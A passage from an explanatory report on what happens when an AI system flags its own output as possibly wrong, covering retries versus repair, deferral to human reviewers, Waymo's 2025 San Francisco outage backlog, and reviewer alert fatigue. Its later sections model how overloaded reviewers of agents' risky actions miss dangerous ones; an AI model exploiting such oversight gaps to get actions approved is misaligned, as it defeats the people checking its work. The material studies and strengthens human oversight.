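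Lean also allows a clean comparison between fresh draws and revisions. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took difficult problems that two models had already failed to solve and gave each model four more attempts, varying the information it received. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
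|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the checker's error message | 40 | 12 |
| The error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model did worse when shown its own failed proof, apparently because this encouraged copying. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof in 61% of its attempts. Adding the error message recovered most of the loss for Qwen, mainly by identifying obsolete syntax, but didn't help DeepSeek-Prover. No form of feedback clearly beat starting again. Over a longer series of attempts, revision also used many more tokens, because the prompt had to include the earlier failures. Qwen's prompt took about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh draw.

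Experiments with small programming models gave similar results. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), fresh draws worked better than repair, and feedback made the smallest models perform worse. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that adding the results of running the code offset the harm of showing the failed program, but repair then only matched fresh draws. A fresh draw is therefore the sensible default for the retailer. If the flag identifies a requirement that the answer missed, the software can add that requirement to the original question and leave out the failed answer.

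The retailer has no proof checker for customer service, but it can improve either the assistant or the check. Looking up the returns policy and adding it to the prompt can make the assistant more likely to be right. If that raised p on a hard question from 0.30 to 0.98, the error rate after retrying would fall from 33% to 0.4%. To improve the check, the retailer can have ordinary software compare the number of days in the answer with the policy. If the combined check missed only 1% of faults, the error rate would be 2.4% even with p still at 0.30.

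A test helps only with the faults it covers, as the code that dropped decimals shows. If the assistant quoted the right period but told the customer to send the headphones to the wrong address, comparing the number of days wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Retrying with a stronger model

A stronger model can raise p without any new information. According to Stroebl and colleagues, switching is necessary when one answer from the stronger model is more likely to be right than an answer from the weaker model that has passed the check. No number of draws from the weaker model can then match the stronger model's accuracy. In their coding experiments, several weaker models fell short of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited draws.

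On the retailer's hard questions, two-thirds of the answers the assistant doesn't flag are right. A stronger model that got 80% of those questions right on its first attempt would do better. If its flags were as good as the assistant's, retrying would reduce its error rate to 5%, compared with 33% for the assistant.

The stronger model's flags may not be as good. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct than arithmetic slips. The evidence is thin, since the strongest of the three models made only 30 errors and corrected five. Han also cites evidence that stronger models' errors are harder for a checker to detect. A model from a different family might at least miss different errors. But if neither model's prompt includes the fourteen-day policy, the stronger model's answer will also be a guess.

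### How many attempts to allow

An operator can find a limit by comparing one more draw with the fallback. Suppose the fallback is a review, which costs c_l, and delivering a wrong answer costs c_w. Let u be the chance that the next draw carries no flag, and e the error rate among such draws, given the flags so far. If the computing cost is negligible, another draw is worthwhile when

u × e × c_w + (1 − u) × c_l < c_l

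The left side covers the two outcomes, an unflagged answer that may be wrong and another flag that leads to a review. Rearranging gives

e < c_l / c_w

A review costs the retailer $4 and an error costs $50, so it should draw again only if fewer than 8% of the answers that pass on that attempt would be wrong. Every flag makes it more likely that the question is hard, so this error rate keeps rising, and the software can stop once it passes 8%. A second attempt is worthwhile, at 6.3%, but a third is not, at 22%.

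The table applies this to the 875 flagged questions, still assuming that reviewers catch every fault.

| Retries before review | Wrong answers delivered | Reviews | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 875 | $3,500 |
| One | 42 | 202 | $2,912 |
| Two | 65 | 97 | $3,657 |
| No limit | 97 | 0 | $4,834 |

One retry saves the retailer $588 a day, but allowing a second makes the total cost higher than with no retries. At night, when the fallback is to abstain at a cost of $6 per question, the limit on e rises to 12%. One retry is still the best choice then, and it cuts the cost of handling the same 875 questions from $5,250 to $3,315.

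The answer depends on the invented mix of easy and hard questions, but Stroebl and colleagues also found low limits on useful attempts in real data. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a negative value, as low as −8, to a wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. When a wrong program was valued at −4, the best number was at most 5 for all four models they compared, and with a large enough penalty it was best not to try at all. They attribute this to the models solving easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones. With the figures they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a single rejection raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%. For some other models, false passes increased much more slowly, which allowed more attempts.

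A related method, drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, also gives most of its benefit early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers, and in the median case accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of its best by the tenth draw. They also warn against choosing the number of draws from a measured curve, because the best point on it may look best only by chance. With a standard method, certifying 64 possible limits on 100 questions to within 3 percentage points took 192,000 answers. The retailer would do better to compare two or three limits chosen in advance, using a reviewed sample that records which attempt produced each answer. A firm limit also caps the bill if someone writes requests designed to trigger many retries.

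### Retrying an action

Unlike the drafts discussed so far, an action may already have had an effect by the time the system discards the output. Suppose the assistant refunds a customer $80 and then flags that the correct amount may have been $60. If the software runs the task again, the assistant may issue a second refund of $60, bringing the total to $140.

Many payment systems let software attach a unique key to each request and make only one payment if the same key arrives twice. The software can therefore safely resend a request when the confirmation is lost, whether or not the first request went through. The key doesn't help correct a wrong amount, because the system will ignore or reject a corrected request that reuses the old key and make a second payment if the request has a new one.

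When the model flags an action it has already completed, the software should first read the payment record. It can then decide whether to recover the $20 or let the customer keep it. If it has no rule for this, it can pass the decision to an employee. It is better for the assistant to propose the refund and for separate software to issue it only after the flag check has run. The retailer can then discard a flagged proposal and generate another without moving any money.

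## Escalation: sending the flagged output to a person

The retailer's calculations so far assume that a $4 review catches every fault and that a reviewer is free whenever a flag arrives during the day, but a real reviewer may be wrong or busy.

### Whether this person will do better on this case

Chow's reject option applies the same penalty to every case the system hands over, so the decision depends only on the model's confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the expected error of the person who receives the case, an approach it called learning to defer. In one of the paper's examples, a model that looks for melanoma is poor at detecting a type without pigment. A rule based on confidence would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the decision despite its low confidence.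 Where the doctor is especially good, the model should hand over cases even when it is fairly confident. The two methods give the same result only if the person is equally reliable on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the fewest errors result from deferring whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a cost of asking. Let p be the model's chance of being right on a case and q the person's. With the retailer's costs, delivering the output costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and escalating it costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w. Escalation is therefore cheaper than delivery when

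q − p > c_l / c_w

For the retailer, the reviewer's chance of being right must exceed the assistant's by more than 8 percentage points. If the reviewer is always right, q is 1 and the rule gives the earlier threshold of 92%.

Suppose a customer asks whether a pair of headphones will work with her hearing aid, and the assistant has a 70% chance of being right. A reviewer who knows the returns policy but little about audio equipment might be right 60% of the time, so escalating to him would cost money and make a correct answer less likely. A colleague in the audio department who is right 98% of the time would be well worth asking.

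q is harder for the retailer to estimate than p, because it requires records of what reviewers decided and what the right answer turned out to be. A reviewer may also be able to get information that the model lacks, for example by telephoning the warehouse. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can concentrate on cases where the person is weak. The retailer can't retrain a model it rents, but it can measure its reviewers' accuracy by topic and route flags accordingly. More recently, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers experts who also receive advice.

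### Deferral in medical screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system Google researchers built to apply this idea to medical images. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It uses the model's score for an image, from 0 (no disease) to 1 (disease), to decide whether to accept the model's reading or send the image to clinicians, who read it without the model's help.

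The researchers trained CoDoC on past cases, using the model's score, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis as established by a biopsy or another test. From these, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician is more reliable at each score. It smooths the estimates because, in a small sample, many different cut-offs can look equally good by chance. The system accepts the model's reading when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

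The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC, which deferred some scans to that process, produced 25% fewer false positives than the process alone and detected cancers at the same rate. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

For tuberculosis, the researchers combined CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them but didn't improve the two strongest, which were already much better than the radiologists. For those systems, the deferral rule gained almost nothing even with the unfair advantage of being trained on the test cases. A rule that used more information than the confidence score might have done better, but a low score was not a good reason to ask a radiologist about those two systems' output.

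All of this used historical data, so no patient's care depended on CoDoC. MASAI, a later trial in Sweden, tested a related system in real clinics. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that the AI group had a 12% lower rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found that the AI reduced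 the reading workload by 44.3%.

MASAI is good evidence that a model's score can help allocate human attention. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial didn't test CoDoC's bolder proposal of leaving some scans to the model alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, likewise finds good support for AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. England launched a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

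### The San Francisco power cut

A radiologist can usually read a deferred scan later that day, but remote staff for Waymo's driverless taxis need to answer much faster. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the assistant gives advice but doesn't take control of the car. Such a request is close to a self-flag, because the software already has a plan and is signalling that the plan may be wrong.

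In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that a car waits until an assistant answers, which usually happens promptly. Over the day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The system coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

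Accounts of the scale conflict. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the city's March 2026 hearing. Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, but only 829 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco also points out. The count also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, and SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals.

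City records show that the delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of the time on hold in a second queue, including most of one 53-minute call. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because refusing new trips didn't move cars that were already blocking roads.

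A single power cut caused cars at intersections across the city to send the same request, so the number of requests on an ordinary day was a poor guide to how many assistants Waymo would need. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

Waiting was also a hazard. A car that stops because its software is uncertain may avoid a collision, but it can block a junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone.

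Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The shortage of help fits that view, but Waymo had also designed its cars to wait for an answer with no apparent time limit. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and has since been adapting them to its present scale.

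Waymo's main remedy was to make many of the requests unnecessary. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. Staff therefore make one decision for the whole region instead of hundreds of separate ones. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

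That change helps only with power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars that couldn't navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Slow replies from assistants may have played no part in those jams.

### How a short surge makes a long queue

The retailer's 875 daily flags take four minutes each to review, or about 58 hours a day in total. Suppose it also offers reviews at night and keeps three reviewers on duty around the clock. Allowing for breaks, the three reviewers together complete 40 reviews an hour. An average of 36.46 flags arrive each hour, so the reviewers are busy 91% of the time and appear to have enough capacity.

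One afternoon a courier's tracking system fails. Customers ask where their parcels are, the assistant can't find out, and for three hours it produces 110 flags an hour. The backlog at the end is

(110 − 40) × 3 = 210 cases

Flags then return to their usual rate, and the reviewers can work through the backlog only with the capacity they have left over. Clearing it takes

210 / (40 − 36.46) ≈ 59 hours

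If the reviewers take cases in order, a customer whose answer enters the queue at the end of the surge waits more than five hours. A day later, new cases still wait about three hours. By the time the queue is empty, the surge has delayed roughly 2,500 reviews, most of them for customers who had nothing to do with the courier.

Recovery is slow because the three reviewers have little spare capacity. A fourth, starting when the surge ends, would cut the recovery time from 59 hours to about 12. Repeated questions could prevent any recovery. If 2% of the 210 waiting customers asked again each hour and triggered another flag, they would add about four cases an hour, which is more than the three reviewers' spare capacity. The software should therefore attach a repeated question to the existing case instead of opening a new one.

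An average also doesn't show the risk of correlated flags. If flags arrived independently, the hourly count would usually stay within about 12 of the average, and the retailer would practically never see 110 in an hour. Such a count therefore almost certainly means many flags have a common cause. An alert set at 60 flags in the past hour would go off about 20 minutes into the surge, when only about 22 cases were waiting.

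An employee could then look for the common cause, then write and check a single answer, for example that tracking is unavailable but parcels are still moving. The software could send that answer to everyone with the same question, much as Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. Reviewers would still need to handle the unrelated cases, and should start with those where delay does the most harm. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a similar system for prioritising problems.

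### What a reviewer must see

Four minutes is enough for a review only if the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the case. In the headphones case, he needs the customer's question, the proposed answer, the current returns policy and the order date. He also needs the reason for the flag, because "40% confident" and "could not find the policy" call for different checks. If the assistant has taken any action, such as cancelling an order, the reviewer also needs the record from the order system, since the assistant's account may be wrong.

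The material should include whatever gives the reviewer an advantage over the model. If the reviewer sees only the text the assistant saw, he may be guessing too, and q may be no higher than p. The retailer could give him access to the warehouse's stock records or let him ask the customer a question.

It's less clear whether he should see the assistant's answer straight away. Checking a draft is quicker than writing an answer, but the draft may influence his judgment. In CoDoC's design, clinicians read deferred cases without the model's opinion, whereas the radiologists in MASAI had the AI's help. Neither study isolates the effect of showing the model's opinion. For a costly decision such as a large refund, the retailer could ask the reviewer to record his own figure before the software reveals the assistant's. This would probably take too long for routine questions, and reviewers find it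 harder to stay attentive as cases pile up.

Finally, reviewers should see how long each customer has been waiting and what the software will do if the review is late. Otherwise they can't tell which case to open first.

### While the request waits, and when nobody answers

Each kind of request needs a safe way to wait, a deadline, and a default action for when the deadline passes. The retailer might choose these:

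| Flagged output | While it waits | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a returns period | Tell the customer that a person is checking, and link to the policy | 15 minutes | Withhold the answer and leave the link |
| Refund of $80 | Keep the money and mark the refund as pending | One working day | Alert a manager, but don't pay |
| Advice about a hot, swelling charging case | Send the prewritten safety message at once | 2 minutes | Repeat the safety message and withhold the advice |

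Meanwhile, the customer can carry on with anything the flag doesn't affect. If she also asked for a receipt, the assistant can send it while the reviewer checks the returns period.

Deadlines also limit the length of the queue. With a 15-minute limit on every case, only cases from the last 15 minutes could be waiting, which is at most about 28 when 110 flags arrive an hour. In the three-hour surge, about 200 customers would lose their review and receive the default response, but delays would return to normal in about three hours instead of 59.

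A default is useful in a surge only if it doesn't depend on the same people. If the retailer told all 200 customers to phone, it might just move the queue to another department. San Francisco's dispatchers ran into this problem when they called Waymo's hotline. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that robotaxi companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The retailer's equivalent would be to train employees from other departments to join the reviewers when the alert goes off.

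The system should also not release output that could do serious or lasting harm just because no reviewer has responded. If unanswered refunds went through automatically, a backlog would let them through unreviewed just when the assistant was producing the most flags. For a minor question, delivering the answer with a warning may be acceptable.

A car has fewer good options while it waits for help. Smith argues that it should either keep moving safely or reach a state of minimal risk, and stopping in an active traffic lane may do neither. If no assistant answers, the car might pull over where it can, or treat the intersection as a four-way stop and proceed. Proceeding could be reasonable when the only problem is a dark signal, but not when the car has also detected a police officer directing traffic. The request for help has to record why the car is uncertain so that the software can choose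 a default that fits the reason.

The retailer should log each expired deadline separately from a reviewer's decision. If the software recorded both as "closed", managers would see 875 completed cases and might not notice that nobody had opened 200 of them.

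## Alert fatigue: what many flags do to reviewers

When a reviewer approves a faulty answer, the retailer pays $4 for the review and still loses $50 to the error. If reviewers miss a share m of the faults that reach them, escalating a flagged output costs on average

$4 + m × (400/875) × $50 = $4 + m × $22.86

Abstention costs $6 per flag, so escalation is cheaper only while the miss rate m is below 2/22.86, or about 9%. The break-even point is 35 missed faults out of the 400 that reviewers receive each day. At a miss rate of 20%, escalation costs $8.57 per flag, and the retailer would save money by withholding every flagged answer and employing no reviewers.

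The limit is stricter if the software retries each flagged question once before review. About 84% of the 202 answers still flagged after the retry are faulty, compared with 46% of the original 875, so a careless approval is more likely to let a fault through. Escalation is then worse than abstention once reviewers miss about 5% of faults. But reviewers also have less than a quarter as many answers to read, and most of them need review.

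### Fatigue, misplaced trust and justified dismissal

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention to alerts when they receive many, most of them useless. Definitions differ on whether it is a mental state or a behavior. The National Library of Medicine's *Alert Fatigue, Health Personnel* describes a mental fatigue that may lead health workers to ignore alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) counts a high rate of dismissed alerts as part of alert fatigue itself. Under that definition, it makes little sense to ask whether fatigue caused the dismissals.

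Suppose the assistant flags its answer that a customer has thirty days to return her headphones, and the reviewer approves the answer anyway. He may have stopped reading flags because most of the ones he saw that morning were false, which is alert fatigue. He may have read this flag but assumed the answer was probably right, which is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Or he may have been right to dismiss the flag, because the retailer had extended the deadline to thirty days for Christmas.

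The approval looks the same in the log in each case, but the remedies differ. Removing useless flags should help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who trusts the assistant too much. If the reviewer was right to approve, the retailer should fix the flag without trying to change how he reviews.

### Override rates in hospitals

Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about possible mistakes as they order drugs. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss without acting on them. A widely repeated range of 49% to 96% comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006). It covers many kinds of drug safety alerts, including warnings about allergies, overdoses, duplicate orders and drug interactions. Only nine of the 17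 papers reviewed gave figures. The main exception to the range was serious overdose warnings, which doctors overrode 27% of the time in one hospital.

Newer figures are similar. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

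It is less clear that a heavier load of alerts causes more overriding. The 2006 review found no relationship between the two, though it had few studies to compare. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, used much better data from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Some of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so two more would roughly halve the likelihood. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

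Seeing more patients made no difference, and clinicians did not respond less over time to six newly introduced reminders, which is evidence against the idea that people simply get used to an alert. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses their patients had. The study also provides little evidence about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

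Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors complained about alerts that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that arrived several at a time, but rarely blamed the total number of alerts. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert from its title or layout and closed it unread.

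This suggests that the retailer's 475 false flags matter more than the total of 875, and that recurring false flags may do the most damage.

### Why the override rate does not measure fatigue

A perfect reviewer would dismiss all 475 of the retailer's false flags and so have an override rate of 54%. A reviewer who dismissed 475 flags at random would have the same override rate but miss about 217 of the 400 flagged faults. The rate can also rise even if reviewers stay just as attentive. If the retailer switched to the more accurate model described earlier, with faults in 2.5% of its outputs, 29% of its flags would be true, and a perfect reviewer would override the other 71%.

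Hospital studies show the same problem when experts judge whether each override was appropriate. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors in intensive care overrode 93% of dosing alerts, and experts agreed with 89% of those overrides. In another, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about dosing for patients with poor kidney function, but experts agreed with only 29% of those overrides. Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 10% of all alerts in the first study and about 55% in the second, despite its lower override rate.

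Response times are ambiguous too. Newton and colleagues found that doctors who dismissed alerts quickly often didn't feel tired by them, and some believed they could recognise the alert at a glance. The alerts they found exhausting were often ones that took a long time to interpret. A reviewer may therefore dismiss a flag quickly because he is experienced or inattentive, or respond slowly because he is careful or can't understand it.

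A better clue to alert fatigue is whether people respond differently to alerts that deserve different responses. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that similar override rates across all types of alert would point more strongly to fatigue. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found nearly that pattern in 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital, reported in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%.

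Many of those overrides may have been right. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and nine in ten alerts concerned a drug other than the one listed in the patient's allergy record. But if doctors had been weighing each alert, override rates would probably have differed more between patients who had already received the drug and patients who hadn't.

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The retailer could measure what share of faults its reviewers catch in their first month and watch whether that share falls. To do so, it needs to know which approved answers were faulty, which the override rate doesn't show.

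### Deferral rules that expect reviewers to tire

The learning-to-defer methods described earlier compare the model's accuracy with the person's, and most treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let it change with the number of cases the person has already handled. In their model, accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

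accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k × (n − n₀)])

Here n is the number of cases handled so far, n₀ is the point where accuracy falls fastest, and k sets how sharply it falls. The system, called FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the person and learns through trial and error when to send another. It might send a hard case to the person early in a session but leave an equally hard one near the end to the model. The operator sets limits on the share of cases the person receives.

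FALCON outperformed four existing methods on four sets of images, and its advantage depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. On one set of photographs, the researchers averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between person and model. FALCON scored 79.6% against the best alternative's 78.8% when the person stayed accurate throughout, and 72.4% against 67.4% when the person tired rapidly. An operator whose reviewers hardly tire would gain little from using FALCON.

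In the paper's section headed "Real-world Human Studies", the only reviewer is a simulated person classifying images of colon tissue. Zhang and colleagues based the simulation on a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They acknowledge that their evaluation relies on simulated people.

Still, even a small decline in reviewers' accuracy could matter. With three reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts, each of the retailer's reviewers would see about 97 flags per shift. If their miss rate rose by 12 percentage points, as it does on the mammogram curve, escalation would cost another $2.74 per flag, which is more than its $2 advantage over abstention. But checking a returns policy is much easier than reading a mammogram, so the retailer's reviewers may not decline as much.

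Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to AI agents that ask a person to approve risky actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. Turan labelled 125 such actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and had a language model score how risky each one was. A simulated reviewer then judged every action above a chosen score. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

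r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, catches 70% of dangerous actions after 40, and only 20% from 65 onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
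|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Danger was therefore lowest when the system escalated 64% to 72% of actions, and escalating everything was more dangerous. This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in real reviewers. If reviewers never tired, escalating everything would have been safest. The curve also assumes that reviewers start out perfect and don't recover during breaks. Turan says that the finding is a modelling result and that a study of real people would have to establish the curve.

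The simulation does show a cost that the retailer's calculation leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 extra flags a day raise the reviewers' miss rate by one percentage point. Reviewers would then miss four more of the 400 faults, which would cost $200. Each extra flag would therefore cost $2 in missed faults as well as $4 in wages, and the retailer should deliver an answer without review when it is at least 88% likely to be right, instead of 92%.

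### People who approve an agent's actions

Coding agents often send users a stream of permission requests, and clicking "approve" without reading them is commonly called "approval fatigue." In Turan's test, the model that scored the actions could catch every dangerous one only by also escalating almost every safe one, although Turan deliberately chose hard cases.

There is much less evidence about how real users behave under that load than there is from hospitals. Turan cites a survey of 59 papers and 21 production systems that lists approval fatigue as under-studied, and believes that even a small pilot would give the first measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions. Until someone measures such a curve, claims that users approve carelessly are based mostly on plausibility and on comparison with other kinds of alert.

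A high approval rate, like a high override rate, wouldn't prove fatigue, because the decisions may be right. Anthropic's study of agents, described earlier, classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so a user who approves nearly everything may be making few serious mistakes. People also differ in how much risk they accept. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. An approval that looks careless to a cautious observer may come from someone who has considered the risk and accepted it. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to show the same users comparable dangerous actions early and late in a session and count how many they stopped each time.

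### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to stop sending useless alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug. They call for research on how to do this safely, since a patient who received a drug may not have tolerated it. Repeated alerts are another obvious target. In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

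Suppose 190 of the retailer's false flags each day concern answers that a reviewer has already approved, word for word, for the same question under the same policy. Suppressing them would save $760 a day and raise flag precision from 46% to 58%. The software should restore these flags whenever the policy changes. A perfect reviewer's override rate would also fall, from 54% to 42%, but that wouldn't show that reviewers were paying more attention, because the retailer would only have removed flags they were right to dismiss.

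It is harder to agree on which alerts are useless when they are not exact repeats. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone, and found limited opportunities to do so. An alert that most people dismiss may still be important for a few patients.

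The evidence for sorting alerts into tiers of urgency is mixed. In one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of less serious ones. In another study, they overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts, 96% of the middle tier and 85% of the least serious. When van der Sijs added the seriousness level to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the extra overrides were of minor warnings. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said that colours and fonts could draw their attention, but one thought any format would stop working after appearing twenty times in a day. The retailer would probably gain more by using tiers to decide which cases reviewers open first than by colouring the flags.

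Hospitals also ask doctors to give a reason for each override. One of the junior doctors said this forced people to at least skim important alerts. But doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often expected the false alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. Requiring a reason may therefore work for a few costly decisions, such as large refunds, but become another automatic click if the retailer demands it for all 875 flags.

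Batching means holding flags and reviewing them together. The 2006 review suggests that a pharmacist or nurse could check some low-value alerts once a day, which would spare doctors the interruptions, but it doesn't test the idea. The retailer's reviewers have no other work to interrupt, and batching would make customers wait longer. Showing several flags on one screen could even do harm, since clinicians in New York were much less likely to accept reminders when they received more per visit.

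The evidence for rotating reviewers is also mostly indirect. The mammogram study suggests that accuracy can fall within a single session, which is a reason to try shorter sessions, but it doesn't show how long a break people need. Junior doctors reported more fatigue at the end of a shift and at the very beginning, when they didn't yet know enough to respond properly. Frequent handovers could therefore replace tired reviewers with ones who don't yet know enough. Some doctors said a change of role had made them pay attention again, but the old habits were likely to return.

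Planted faults mainly measure reviewers' attention. The retailer would put answers it knows to be wrong into the queue, each with an ordinary-looking flag, and count how many the reviewers approve. The software would have to keep these answers from reaching customers. Reviewing 20 planted faults a day for 20 days would cost $1,600. If the reviewers missed 20 of the 400, their true miss rate would probably be between 3% and 8%, below the 9% limit. With only 100 planted faults and five misses, the range would be roughly 2% to 11%, too wide to show whether escalation was worth paying for. The planted faults also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the measured rate will be misleading. None of these hospital studies tested whether planting faults makes people more attentive.

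### From hospital alerts to self-flags

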